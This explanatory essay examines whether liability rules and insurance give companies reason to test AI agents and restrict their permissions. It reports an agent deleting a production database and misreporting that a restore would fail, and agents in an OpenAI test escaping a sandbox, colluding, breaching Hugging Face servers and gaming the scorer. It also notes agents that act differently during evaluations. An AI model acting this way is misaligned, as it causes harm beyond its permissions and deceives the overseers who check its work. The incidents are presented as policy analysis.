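# Insurance and liability as incentives for testing AI agents and limiting their permissions

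## What AI agents can break, and who controls their tests and permissions

Liability law makes one party pay another for harm, and insurance lets a party pay a fixed price in advance to pass a later loss to an insurer. Economists and lawyers have long argued that the prospect of paying makes people more careful, and that insurance can make them less so. People now apply this argument to AI agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human oversight. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle purchases, and agents have already deleted live data and broken into another company's computers. Some researchers and insurers think that if companies had to bear the cost of such failures, they would test their agents more thoroughly and allow them to do less. Others expect companies to spend the money on lawyers and contract terms instead.

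### Agents, tools and permissions

There is no agreed definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists common features: agents plan and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. A language model does the planning, and tools let it act. A tool is any software the model can call to affect something beyond its own text, for instance to write to a file, change a database record or send a payment. A model without tools can still mislead people, but it can't delete data itself.

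Permissions determine what an agent can do with its tools. An agent with read access to a customer database can look up an address, and one with write access can change or erase it. A company can confine an agent to a sandbox (an isolated computer where mistakes should affect nothing else), let it into internal systems, or connect it to outside services. It can also limit how much the agent spends and require a person's approval for its actions. IMDA describes a scale of oversight that runs from a person approving every step to the agent acting alone, in which case someone may review the record later. In between, the agent stops for approval only at critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. Credentials, the passwords and keys an agent uses to log in, are also a kind of permission. A stolen key is much less useful to a thief if it expires after an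 hour than if it is permanent and shared by ten agents.

Companies mostly grant broad permissions because narrow ones are a nuisance. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, describes a hypothetical organisation that puts an agent in charge of procurement approvals. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent wide access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. A better model might not have helped. Narrower access would have limited the loss but added some friction every working day, and any financial incentive to restrict access has to outweigh that friction.

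An evaluation is a structured test of what an agent can do, how often it fails and how it behaves under attack. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes performance evaluations, which run an agent on its intended tasks in a realistic setting, from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke unsafe behaviour. Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject. IMDA wants testers to check whether an agent completes its task, follows company policy and uses its tools correctly.

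AI agents can cause fairly ordinary kinds of damage. IMDA lists mistakes, such as booking a medical appointment on the wrong date, as well as unauthorized actions, biased decisions, data breaches and disruption of connected systems. Who pays depends more on whose property the agent damages than on the kind of damage. The loss may fall on the company that uses the agent, as when the agent wipes that company's records, or on a customer or stranger, who may then sue.

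### Who controls what

More than one company is usually responsible for an agent. The model developer trains the language model, the agent vendor builds an agent on that model and sells it, and the deployer puts the agent into use. Trout and colleagues give Anthropic and OpenAI as examples of developers, Cursor and Harvey as vendors, and JP Morgan Chase and Kaiser Permanente as deployers.

| Party | Tests it can run | Permissions it controls |
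|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Tests of the model itself: dangerous abilities, resistance to attack | Default safeguards in the model and its service |
| Agent vendor | Tests of the whole agent, with its tools, on typical tasks | Which tools the agent has; default read and write access; where it stops for approval |
| Deployer | Trials on its own systems and data | Credentials, spending limits, and who approves what |

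No single party controls everything in the table. A hospital can't retrain the model inside its scheduling agent, and the model's developer usually doesn't know which passwords the hospital has given the agent. The roles also overlap, since a company that trains models may also sell agents and use them itself. IMDA observes that accountability can become diffuse when several parties are involved at different stages, and it asks organisations to define each party's responsibilities clearly.

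### The Replit deletion

Replit runs a platform on which people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses, was trying it out when the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. This happened during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that the restore function wouldn't work in his case, but he recovered the data himself.

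Most of the story comes from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the central fact, that an agent working in development had deleted data from the live production database. He called this "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible.

Permissions clearly fell short. The freeze was an instruction, which a model may not follow. Withholding write access blocks the command whatever the model produces. Trout and colleagues class the case as an alignment failure, meaning that the agent pursued something its user didn't intend. That is a fair description of the model's behaviour, but the simpler remedy was to keep development agents out of production databases, which Replit then began to do. Whether testing also fell short is harder to say, because Masad's public statements don't describe what tests Replit had run. A basic check of what the agent could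 write to would have revealed the problem.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The second, larger case comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company meant to keep the test sandboxes off the internet and the agents working separately. Agents got round both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

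Investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and from the research group Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and that about 700 of them went on to join the attack. Most of the activity seems to have been meant to trick the test's automatic scorer into giving a pass.

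These agents were not supposed to have internet access or contact with one another, but the enforcement of those limits failed. The testing was also badly set up, in ways that had little to do with the sandbox. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received a task that the test's builders had accidentally made impossible. OpenAI had also left off the safeguards that its customers' agents run under, and its monitoring of the models' written reasoning did not cover these tests. OpenAI later estimated that, if it had, the monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could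 fall more than a hundredfold under the ordinary ChatGPT set-up.

People also missed warning signs. Axios reports that an internal team had seen some of the behaviour in late May, and that when a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, on-call staff decided the test could continue.

These explanations come from OpenAI. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the outside investigators, notes that the inquiry's agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards (Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, lists the other exclusions). So no independent investigator has checked the hundredfold figure or the claim about the missed day, and a company in OpenAI's position has some reason to prefer an account in which its existing tools would have worked.

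Even with that discount, the case complicates the idea that more testing means fewer accidents, because the test itself caused the accident. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to learn what the models could do, so containment depended almost entirely on the sandbox. An incentive that rewards more tests of this kind without also rewarding better containment could increase losses.

### The vocabulary of paying

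A company can be held strictly liable for harm, which means it pays however careful it was, or it can be liable for negligence, which requires that it failed to take reasonable care. In a negligence case, a court will ask how a careful company would have tested the agent and limited its permissions. Which rule covers an agent's mistakes depends on statutes and court rulings that differ from place to place.

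The premium is the price of an insurance policy. The deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays, and the policy limit is the most the insurer will pay, typically across all claims in a year. An exclusion is a clause that removes some kind of loss from coverage. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Deductibles help reduce it because the policyholder bears part of every loss.

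Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of destroying data worth $1 million, and an approval step that costs $5,000 a year in staff time would cut the chance to 1%. The step would reduce the expected loss from $20,000 to $10,000 a year. A company that bears the whole loss should add the step, because it spends $5,000 to reduce its expected loss by $10,000. If the data belong to a customer and the company owes nothing for their loss, it has no financial reason to add the step.

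Now suppose the company does owe for the loss but has insurance, with a $100,000 deductible and a premium that doesn't depend on whether it uses approval steps. The step saves the company 1% of $100,000, or $1,000, so again it isn't worth the $5,000 cost. The remaining $9,000 of the benefit goes to the insurer. The step is worth it to the company only if the insurer lowers the premium by more than $4,000 in return. This is an example of moral hazard, and such a discount is the remedy that advocates of insurance have in mind.

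### Five links between a loss and better behaviour

For the cost of accidents to improve testing or narrow permissions, all of the following have to hold.

1. Someone traces the harm to the agent and to what went wrong.
2. Someone owes money for it.
3. The cost reaches a party that controls tests or permissions.
4. That cost falls when the tests or permissions improve.
5. The party responds, and losses fall.

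One break is enough to lose the effect, and the two incidents suggest where breaks are likely. Tracing worked in the Hugging Face case, but under unusually good conditions. OpenAI had its own records and connected the break-in to its agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The outside investigators then spent six days on OpenAI's premises with about 1,300 agent transcripts, and still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A small firm with corrupted records and no access to anyone's logs would find tracing much harder. In the procurement example from the Australian Signals Directorate, the attacker's actions look legitimate even in the victim's own logs, because the attacker used a trusted agent's identity.

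The Replit case shows that the party that could have prevented a loss may bear little of it. Replit controlled the relevant default setting. NDTV reported that Masad promised Lemkin a refund, which would have covered very little of the damage if the data had been permanently lost. Replit still changed its defaults within days, so bad publicity evidently has some effect. When more parties are involved, almost any of them could end up bearing the loss. A legal commentary in the National Law Review warns that responsibility fragments when a developer, an evaluation vendor and a deployer each control part of a system, and it advises companies to examine contract clauses in which one firm agrees to cover another's losses. Such clauses can shift losses away from the party with control as easily as towards it.

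The cost also has to fall when a company makes its agents safer, so an insurer or a court must be able to tell a safer agent from a riskier one. Test results are the obvious evidence, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies caution that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. The agents also got out of OpenAI's sandbox even though the company had tested and validated it.

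Finally, a company can respond to a cost without making its agents any safer. It can produce more paperwork, or use fewer agents, which reduces accidents but doesn't improve testing. It can also add an ineffective approval step. An employee who clicks "approve" fifty times a day without reading will satisfy the policy but stop very few bad payments. IMDA worries about automation bias, people's habit of trusting a system that has usually been right, and recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works.

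## The case for making developers pay for the harm

Supporters of liability expect it to produce more than paperwork, because a company that has to pay for harm can look for the cheapest way to prevent it and knows its own agents better than outsiders do. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has probably made this case at the greatest length. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) starts from the idea of a negative externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. A developer earns money from an agent, and its customer saves on wages. If the agent helps to empty a stranger's bank account, the stranger takes the loss, and the developer and customer had little financial reason to prevent it. Tort law, under which people sue over harms other than broken contracts, can move that loss back to the developer and customer.

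Weil is less worried about customers. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he grants that they put some pressure on sellers even without the law, since they can demand compensation or switch to a competitor. Replit's quick change of defaults after the Lemkin deletion fits that. Customers can also negotiate over who pays for harm. In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), Weil and Mackenzie Arnold would let developers, intermediary companies and users divide liability by contract, except for harm to third parties, who had no chance to negotiate.

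Safety rules, unlike liability, require regulators to know in advance which precautions work, and Weil doubts that they do. Even the leading developers don't know how to make a very capable system reliably safe, but they are in the best position to find out, because they can redesign the system, study its inner workings or test it harder before release. Weil used to advocate carbon taxes, but in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) he told Daniel Filan why he doesn't want a similar tax on AI. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car. He expects that nobody will be able to measure an AI system's risk accurately in advance, but that someone it harms will usually be able to identify the system and sue.

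That may be optimistic for agents. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that a single task may involve many copies of several companies' models, and that some of those copies may no longer exist by the time anyone investigates.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Economists define the best level of care as the one that minimizes the cost of precautions plus the expected loss from accidents. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005), Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School explains that people who expect to pay for all the harm they cause will choose that level, and will take up a risky activity only if its benefits exceed the expected harm. Some tests cost more than the losses they prevent, so the theory doesn't recommend as much testing as possible.

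In an invented example, a vendor sells shops an agent that handles refunds. Each year there is a 4% chance that the agent leaks shoppers' bank details to thieves, who steal $5 million, so the expected loss is $200,000 a year. A more thorough evaluation costs $60,000 a year and cuts the chance to 2.5%, which lowers the expected loss by $75,000, to $125,000. A vendor that bears the whole loss buys the evaluation, because doing so leaves it $15,000 a year better off on average.

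Now suppose a contract or a statute caps the vendor's liability at $1 million. The evaluation prevents as much theft as before, but it saves the vendor only 1.5% of $1 million, or $15,000. The other $60,000 of the benefit goes to the shoppers, so the vendor doesn't buy the evaluation. The vendor would have to be liable for at least $4 million of the $5 million for the evaluation to pay for itself, so even a fairly high cap can remove the incentive.

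Other things can weaken it just as much, as these variations on the example show:

| Situation | Yearly saving to the vendor | Does it buy the $60,000 evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays the full $5 million | $75,000 | Yes |
| Liability capped at $1 million | $15,000 | No |
| No cap, but victims win compensation only half the time | $37,500 | No |
| No cap, but the vendor believes the risk is a quarter of its true size | $18,750 | No |

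When victims often fail to recover damages, economists recommend raising the award. If only half of all cases succeed, doubling the award to $10 million restores the original incentive. Overconfidence is harder to fix. In *Efficient liability law*, Franzoni finds that under strict liability, injurers choose their level of precaution based on their own beliefs about the risk. When injurers think the risk is lower than their victims do, he recommends strict liability with damages above the actual harm. Weil proposes compulsory insurance, because an insurer that doesn't share the vendor's optimism will still charge for the risk.

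### What a court can check about testing

In principle, a negligence rule would give the same result as strict liability in the refund case. A court that knew the figures would call the vendor careless for saving $60,000 at an expected cost of $75,000 to other people, and could do so even if no other vendor ran such evaluations. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat operator breached its duty of care by not having a working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly went without one. The court based its reasoning on the relative cost of a receiver.

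A court can find out whether the vendor ran an evaluation, whether other vendors run similar ones, and what staff did about the failures they found. The injured person has to prove that some further test would have prevented this particular leak, which is much harder to establish. Weil therefore expects developers who take the usual precautions to win. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he imagines that OpenAI puts a model through standard red teaming and evaluations, but someone then gets round its safeguards and uses it for a massive internet scam. He thinks OpenAI would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. The tugboat case suggests that he may be a little too pessimistic about courts, although they can judge a radio much more easily than an evaluation.

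Courts also tend to ask narrow questions in negligence cases. Weil observes that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Shavell's older paper, *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, makes the general point that drivers who must pay for every accident have a reason to drive less as well as to drive carefully, while those who pay only when careless have no such reason to drive less.

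Under strict liability, the court no longer has to answer most of these questions, though it must still decide whether the agent caused the harm and how large the harm was. The company decides what to do about the risk, and it has a reason to consider steps that no court would think to demand. It might delay a release for six months until better tools exist for studying the model, sell the agent to fewer shops, or develop a test that nobody runs yet. Weil considers the incentive to develop new tests especially valuable because he thinks a negligence rule only pushes companies towards well-established practices.

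Weil gives the example of an agent that a user tells to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides the evidence from the user, who has done nothing careless. To hold the developer liable, the victims would have to name a specific precaution it should have taken, and they may not be able to. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, Senate Bill 358, for cases like this. Under the bill, the model developer would pay when the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. This would give the victims someone to sue, but the developer isn't always the party that could prevent the harm most cheaply, because a different company may have connected the agent to its email account.

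American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting, and Weil wants them to add the training and deployment of unpredictable AI systems. He concedes that courts are unlikely to do so at present. The doctrine also fits ordinary agents poorly. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his own research, says that the doctrine requires a highly significant risk of physical harm, and the refund agent could cause only financial harm. The doctrine also applies only to uncommon activities. Shavell (2018) calls that condition a serious mistake because it exempts every dangerous activity that many people engage in. Agents will become harder to bring under the doctrine as they become more popular, unless the condition is removed. Legislatures would probably have to create strict liability for agents like the refund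 agent.

Some critics worry that full liability would hold back useful products. Weil replies that developers would slow down only when their expected liability came close to the benefits, and that they should slow down then. This reply is strongest when the developer and its customers collect most of the benefits. When an agent also benefits people who pay nothing for it, full liability could discourage a product that is good on balance, and Weil would correct that with subsidies.

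### Damages that nobody can pay

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it owes. Its assets then limit what it pays, like the cap in the refund example. Shavell concludes that such parties take too little care and engage in the risky activity too often, because they won't pay the full damages.

Strict liability isn't always the better rule for small companies. Suppose the refund vendor has no cap but only $2 million in assets. Under strict liability, the evaluation saves it 1.5% of $2 million, or $30,000, so the vendor doesn't buy it. Under negligence, if the court knows enough to demand this evaluation, a vendor that runs it owes nothing when a leak happens. The evaluation then saves 4% of $2 million, or $80,000, and the vendor buys it. So negligence can get more testing out of a small company, but only if the court can tell which test to demand, which Weil doubts.

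The largest developers can easily pay for a $5 million theft, but not for a catastrophe. Weil told Filan that liability policies usually cover at most about $10 billion. Filan calculated that this would cover about 1,000 deaths, at the roughly $10 million that American regulators assign to a life. Once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care whether the harm could be ten times larger.

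Weil proposes that courts charge for the large risk when a smaller accident reveals it. They would do this through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the harm. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation totals $10 million. Suppose the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk was $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

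The threat of punitive damages works only if companies expect smaller accidents to come first. If a developer thought there was a one-in-ten chance of a lawsuit over such an accident, its expected bill for a $2 billion risk would be $200 million, unless courts raised the award to make up the difference. By Weil's rule of thumb, if there are 1,000 of these "warning shots" for every catastrophe, punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the maximum that a company can insure. He puts that maximum at $10 billion, so the limit would be $10 trillion. With only ten warning shots per catastrophe, it would be $100 billion. He also worries that developers might eliminate the small, embarrassing accidents without reducing the large risk, so he would set high punitive damages only where the precautions against the small accident would also have helped against the large one.

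It's doubtful that courts could apply any of this today. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, well beyond ordinary carelessness. Courts have been reluctant, on constitutional grounds, to let them far exceed ordinary compensation, and in Weil's example they are 200 times as large. Courts also have no precedent for calculating them from a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil thinks judges are unlikely to change their minds. He notes that Shavell and the economist Mitchell Polinsky, whom he calls "much more prestigious people than I am", asked courts for a more modest reform of punitive damages long ago, and courts ignored them.

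The award also depends on the probability of catastrophe. If the true figure were 0.02% rather than 0.2%, the total award should be $200 million rather than $2 billion, and it's hard to see how a jury could tell the difference. The Hugging Face break-in would be a natural test. Lawyers for one side could point to the scale of the attack, and lawyers for the other to the agents' narrow aim and OpenAI's claim that such behaviour is much rarer in its ordinary set-up. All of this is relevant, but a jury couldn't derive a probability of catastrophe from it. Weil says that juries need only be right on average, and that they will at least know more after an accident than a regulator knew before it. Both claims are plausible, but being right on average helps little if there are only two or three such cases, and errors could easily run in one direction when everyone is guessing at events that have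 never occurred.

A legislature could remove the recklessness requirement and announce the rule before the first accident, which Weil thinks is the more realistic route. The notice for his February 2026 talk (Harvard College, 2026) still includes his plan for strict liability, punitive damages for uninsurable risks, and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities.

### Costs and gaps

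In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argues that strict enterprise liability, which applies strict liability to companies that sell AI commercially, could leave the people it protects worse off. If a delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's leg, the pedestrian's health insurance may already cover the hospital bill. Under strict liability, the robot's maker would buy liability insurance against the same bill and add the cost to its prices, so the public would pay for overlapping cover. Geistfeld accepts that strict liability might reduce accidents, but he argues that it still harms the public if the extra insurance costs more than the added safety is worth.

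Kyle Logue draws the opposite conclusion from the same health insurance. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, he argues that health and disability insurers don't adjust premiums according to which AI products people use, so consumers have no financial reason to avoid the dangerous ones. Any response to the cost of injuries therefore has to come from the AI companies. But he limits this argument to physical harm and rejects enterprise liability for AI that gives financial or legal advice. Geistfeld's objection seems weaker for many of the losses that agents cause today. If an agent deletes a small firm's customer records, health insurance doesn't cover the loss, and if the firm has no other policy that does, liability wouldn't duplicate existing coverage.

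Liability also does little to fund safety research that everyone can use, as Weil himself says in *The limits of liability* (2024). Suppose, again with invented figures, that a method for catching agents that cheat on evaluations costs $5 million to develop and would save each of 20 vendors $500,000. Together they would save $10 million, but no single vendor will spend $5 million to save $500,000, and each would rather copy the method from whoever pays for it. This limits Weil's claim that strict liability encourages companies to find new precautions, because each company will spend no more than it expects to save. Weil suggests funding such research through prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy.

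Liability may also discourage companies from writing down what they know. Records of warning signs, like those that OpenAI staff saw before the Hugging Face break-in, help investigators prevent the next accident, but they also help plaintiffs prove carelessness or recklessness, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company not to produce them. For now, this concern is mostly an inference from incentives, but it applies directly to testing because evaluations create records of hazards.

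Strict liability should ease the problem somewhat, since victims can win compensation without showing what the company knew. Weil's punitive damages would bring it back, because they depend on how large a risk the company should have recognised when it deployed the system. An internal report that put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% would be a plaintiff's best evidence. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a standard of care that requires agent developers to keep logs detailed enough for a later investigation, so a company without logs would have failed in its duty. That would help preserve a record of what an agent did, but it would do little about evaluations that the company decided not to run.

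## The case for insurers as private safety inspectors

An insurer that may have to pay for harm can examine a company's precautions before selling it a policy, while a court examines them after someone has been harmed. The insurer can also demand an evaluation that the company would otherwise have skipped. In 2012 the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers do much of what regulators do, since they have to estimate how much harm an activity causes and decide which safety measures are worth having.

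*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies this idea to the companies that train the most advanced AI models. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, is a shorter and more enthusiastic version. It describes the pressure on smaller AI vendors, which need safeguards to get insurance and insurance to win contracts with large companies.

All three have a commercial interest in the argument. Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist founded Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which arranges insurance for AI agents and develops the accompanying standards and audits. The company didn't fund the 2025 paper, which had support from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Trout says he finished the research before he joined.

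### The insurer's tools

Trout, following Ben-Shahar and Logue, gives several reasons why an insurer would want fewer accidents, even though accidents are the reason people buy insurance. Once an insurer has sold a policy, every accident it prevents adds to its profit. Lower risks also allow lower prices, which attract customers from competitors, and large companies often buy insurance partly for the safety advice that comes with it.

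The best-known tool is the risk-based premium, which falls when the policyholder takes measures that reduce expected losses. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of companies that covers nuclear plants, sends engineers to inspect each site and can add a surcharge to the basic premium based on what they find. Deductibles are another tool, though the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz object that a deductible is just an absence of insurance. Trout accepts this but thinks even a small deductible can change behaviour considerably.

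Whether the refund agent's vendor pays for testing depends heavily on how the insurer sets the premium. A $60,000 evaluation would cut the yearly chance of a $5 million theft from 4% to 2.5%. Suppose the vendor now has a policy that covers the whole loss above a $250,000 deductible, at a premium that ignores evaluations. The evaluation saves the vendor 1.5% of $250,000, or $3,750 a year, so the vendor skips it. The insurer would have saved the other $71,250 in expected claims. If the premium matches the risk exactly, the insurer lowers it by that $71,250, and the vendor saves the full $75,000. A smaller discount can also make the evaluation worth buying, but it must exceed $56,250, which is almost four-fifths of what the insurer saves.

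An insurer will offer a large discount for testing only if it can tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one. Otherwise it has to price by things it can easily check, such as revenue or sector. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, an unsigned research memo, gives the example of two AI developers in the same price band, only one of which tests rigorously and releases its models in stages. They pay about the same, so the careful developer subsidises the careless one. The memo also lists shallower evaluations, such as red teaming that tries only the obvious attacks, as a likely form of moral hazard in AI companies. It is also hard to determine whether test results are good enough to set a price.

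An insurer can avoid some of this difficulty by making a precaution a condition of cover. Cyber insurers often require multi-factor authentication, so that a password alone isn't enough to log in. Trout suggests that insurers could require AI vendors to adopt defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent will read. To set such a condition, the insurer needs to know that the precaution generally works, but not how many dollars it saves at this vendor. The refund vendor's insurer could refuse to sell a policy without the evaluation, and could cut the premium by enough to leave both insurer and vendor better off.

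Conditions in a policy have little effect unless the insurer monitors whether the policyholder keeps to them. Car insurers do this with devices that record how people drive. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) cites an American study in which safer drivers tended to sign up for monitoring in return for a possible discount, and became 30% safer still. The result is encouraging, but these drivers volunteered, and a vendor that neglects safety is unlikely to do so. The paper also reports that cyber insurers used to rely on long annual questionnaires and now scan their policyholders' systems continuously. Insurers should be able to monitor AI agents in a similar way, because agents run on software that can record what they do.

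Refusing to insure a company is potentially an insurer's strongest tool, but it matters only if the company needs insurance. A small vendor may need it because its customers require it. A large developer that can sell its models without insurance can ignore the refusal, unless the law requires insurance.

The insurer can also refuse to pay after an accident if the vendor broke the terms of the policy, for instance through gross negligence. This gives the vendor a reason to keep the promises it made when it applied. But liability insurance is meant to compensate people the vendor harms, so if the insurer refuses and the vendor can't pay either, the victim bears the loss.

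Finally, insurers can pay for safety research that no single policyholder would fund. An insurer that covered all 20 vendors in the earlier example would avoid up to $10 million in claims, so it could afford the $5 million method for catching agents that cheat on evaluations. It would need to cover more than ten vendors to save more than it spent, and it would lose part of the benefit if competing insurers copied the method and undercut its prices. American insurers have funded shared research, such as crash tests for cars, but Trout calls this kind of cooperation the exception.

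### When insurance reduces harm overall

Insurers need most of these tools to counter moral hazard, the tendency of companies to take less care when insurance covers their losses. The refund vendor with enough money to pay for the theft would have bought the evaluation if it had been uninsured. Trout's model starts from the level of care that would be best for society and subtracts whatever already makes companies less careful than that. It then subtracts moral hazard and adds the effect of the insurer's efforts. Insurance has what Trout calls a net regulatory effect when those efforts outweigh the moral hazard, so that less harm occurs than if the company had no insurance.

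So insurance can improve a company's precautions only if the company isn't already taking the right amount of care. The table covers three versions of the refund vendor, each with the same policy as before. It shows how much the $60,000 evaluation appears to save the vendor each year, assuming premiums equal expected claims.

| Vendor | No insurance | Flat premium | Premium that tracks risk |
|---|---|---|---|
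| Can pay the full $5 million | $75,000: buys it | $3,750: doesn't | $75,000: buys it |
| Has only $2 million | $30,000: doesn't | $3,750: doesn't | $75,000: buys it |
| Can pay, but believes the risk is a quarter of its true size | $18,750: doesn't | About $940: doesn't | About $72,200: buys it |

In the first row, insurance at best does no harm. In the other two, it leads to an evaluation that wouldn't otherwise have happened, but only if the premium tracks the risk. The overconfident vendor responds to the premium because, as Weil argued, the insurer doesn't share its optimism.

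But neither of those vendors is likely to buy the policy voluntarily. The one with $2 million in assets can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss without insurance is $80,000 a year, while full cover plus the evaluation would cost it about $185,000. The overconfident vendor would think a fair premium was four times too high. The companies that insurance could improve the most are often those that don't want it, so Trout recommends compulsory cover.

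The model is useful mainly for identifying where to look for these effects. Trout relies mostly on economic theory and doesn't try to estimate their size, and he acknowledges that few studies are powerful enough to show whether insurance reduces losses overall.

### What makes AI developers too careless

Trout then looks for the same kinds of problem among the leading AI developers, and gives a lot of weight to the race for market share. Developers have a commercial reason to fix failures that annoy their customers, such as made-up facts, but hardly anyone switches developer because a competitor is less likely to cause a disaster that has never happened. So Trout expects companies to neglect rare, severe risks, especially start-ups that are losing money and have promised investors rapid growth. He cites press reports that developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them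 only after release, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts said that safety research should have a higher priority. The survey measures what researchers want, so it is only indirect evidence that companies spend too little.

The free-rider problem described above applies to the industry's reputation as well as to safety research. The public reaction to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania hurt the whole American nuclear industry. If one AI developer caused a comparable accident, its competitors would suffer much of the damage, so each developer has too little reason to prevent one. Good intentions wouldn't solve this, because when many developers decide independently whether a system is safe to release, the most optimistic of them effectively makes the decision, and that developer is also the most likely to be wrong.

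Trout lists overconfidence as well. AI companies are young, investors reward their founders for taking risks, and nobody in the industry has yet learned from a true catastrophe. He also considers whether developers expect the government to rescue them or pay for the clean-up, but notes that a public backlash would make a rescue less likely.

Insolvency matters much less in Trout's account than in Weil's. Trout asks which developers could pay $20 billion, about the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Smaller companies such as Mistral probably couldn't, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to raise the money from investors. His figures are from the first half of 2025, and the largest start-ups have grown a lot since then, which strengthens his conclusion. Trout previously thought insolvency was the main problem and says the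 result surprised him, but his 2026 article still includes insolvency as a problem for large enough catastrophes.

Trout supports this with a thought experiment about whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. He suspects they would not. If he is right, they probably wouldn't respond much to an insurance premium either, since it is a far smaller sum. Trout partly accepts this, writing that insurers who could only charge accurate premiums would not change a company's incentive to put competition first. His case for insuring the largest developers therefore depends mostly on insurers' other tools, such as conditions of cover, refusal to insure and shared research. Where the law requires a company to have cover, the ability to refuse it gives an insurer roughly the power of a licensing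 authority.

### Why catastrophes come first

Trout expects insurance to help most with rare accidents that cause more than $100 million of harm to people who aren't the company's customers. Customers' choices do least to prevent these accidents, and developers find them easiest to ignore. One of his examples is a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The Hugging Face break-in, seven months after his paper appeared, resembles the beginning of that scenario.

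Insurers also have more reason to put effort into large risks than small ones. When they enter a new market for small risks, they tend to sell limited policies, see what claims come in and adjust the price afterwards. That is reasonable if the typical claim is a few thousand dollars, but a single catastrophe could bankrupt an insurer before it could adjust its prices. Insurance professionals told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. Studies of pollution insurance that he cites fit this pattern. Insurance seems to have reduced harm from severe accidents such as oil spills, but it seems to have had little benefit, or made matters worse, for frequent, minor pollution.

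This makes the paper less helpful to Trout's employer than one might expect. He sees the least need for insurers to step in over ordinary agent failures, such as a wrong refund or a deleted database, because dissatisfied customers already punish the vendor. He accepts that business customers often can't judge how reliable an agent is, and that an insurer's approval could help them. Start-ups and established insurers already sell cover for these failures, but he says it's too early to tell whether it makes vendors more careful. In the joint article, Trout and his colleagues are much more confident that it will, though they admit that insurers still lack good risk models for the most advanced systems.

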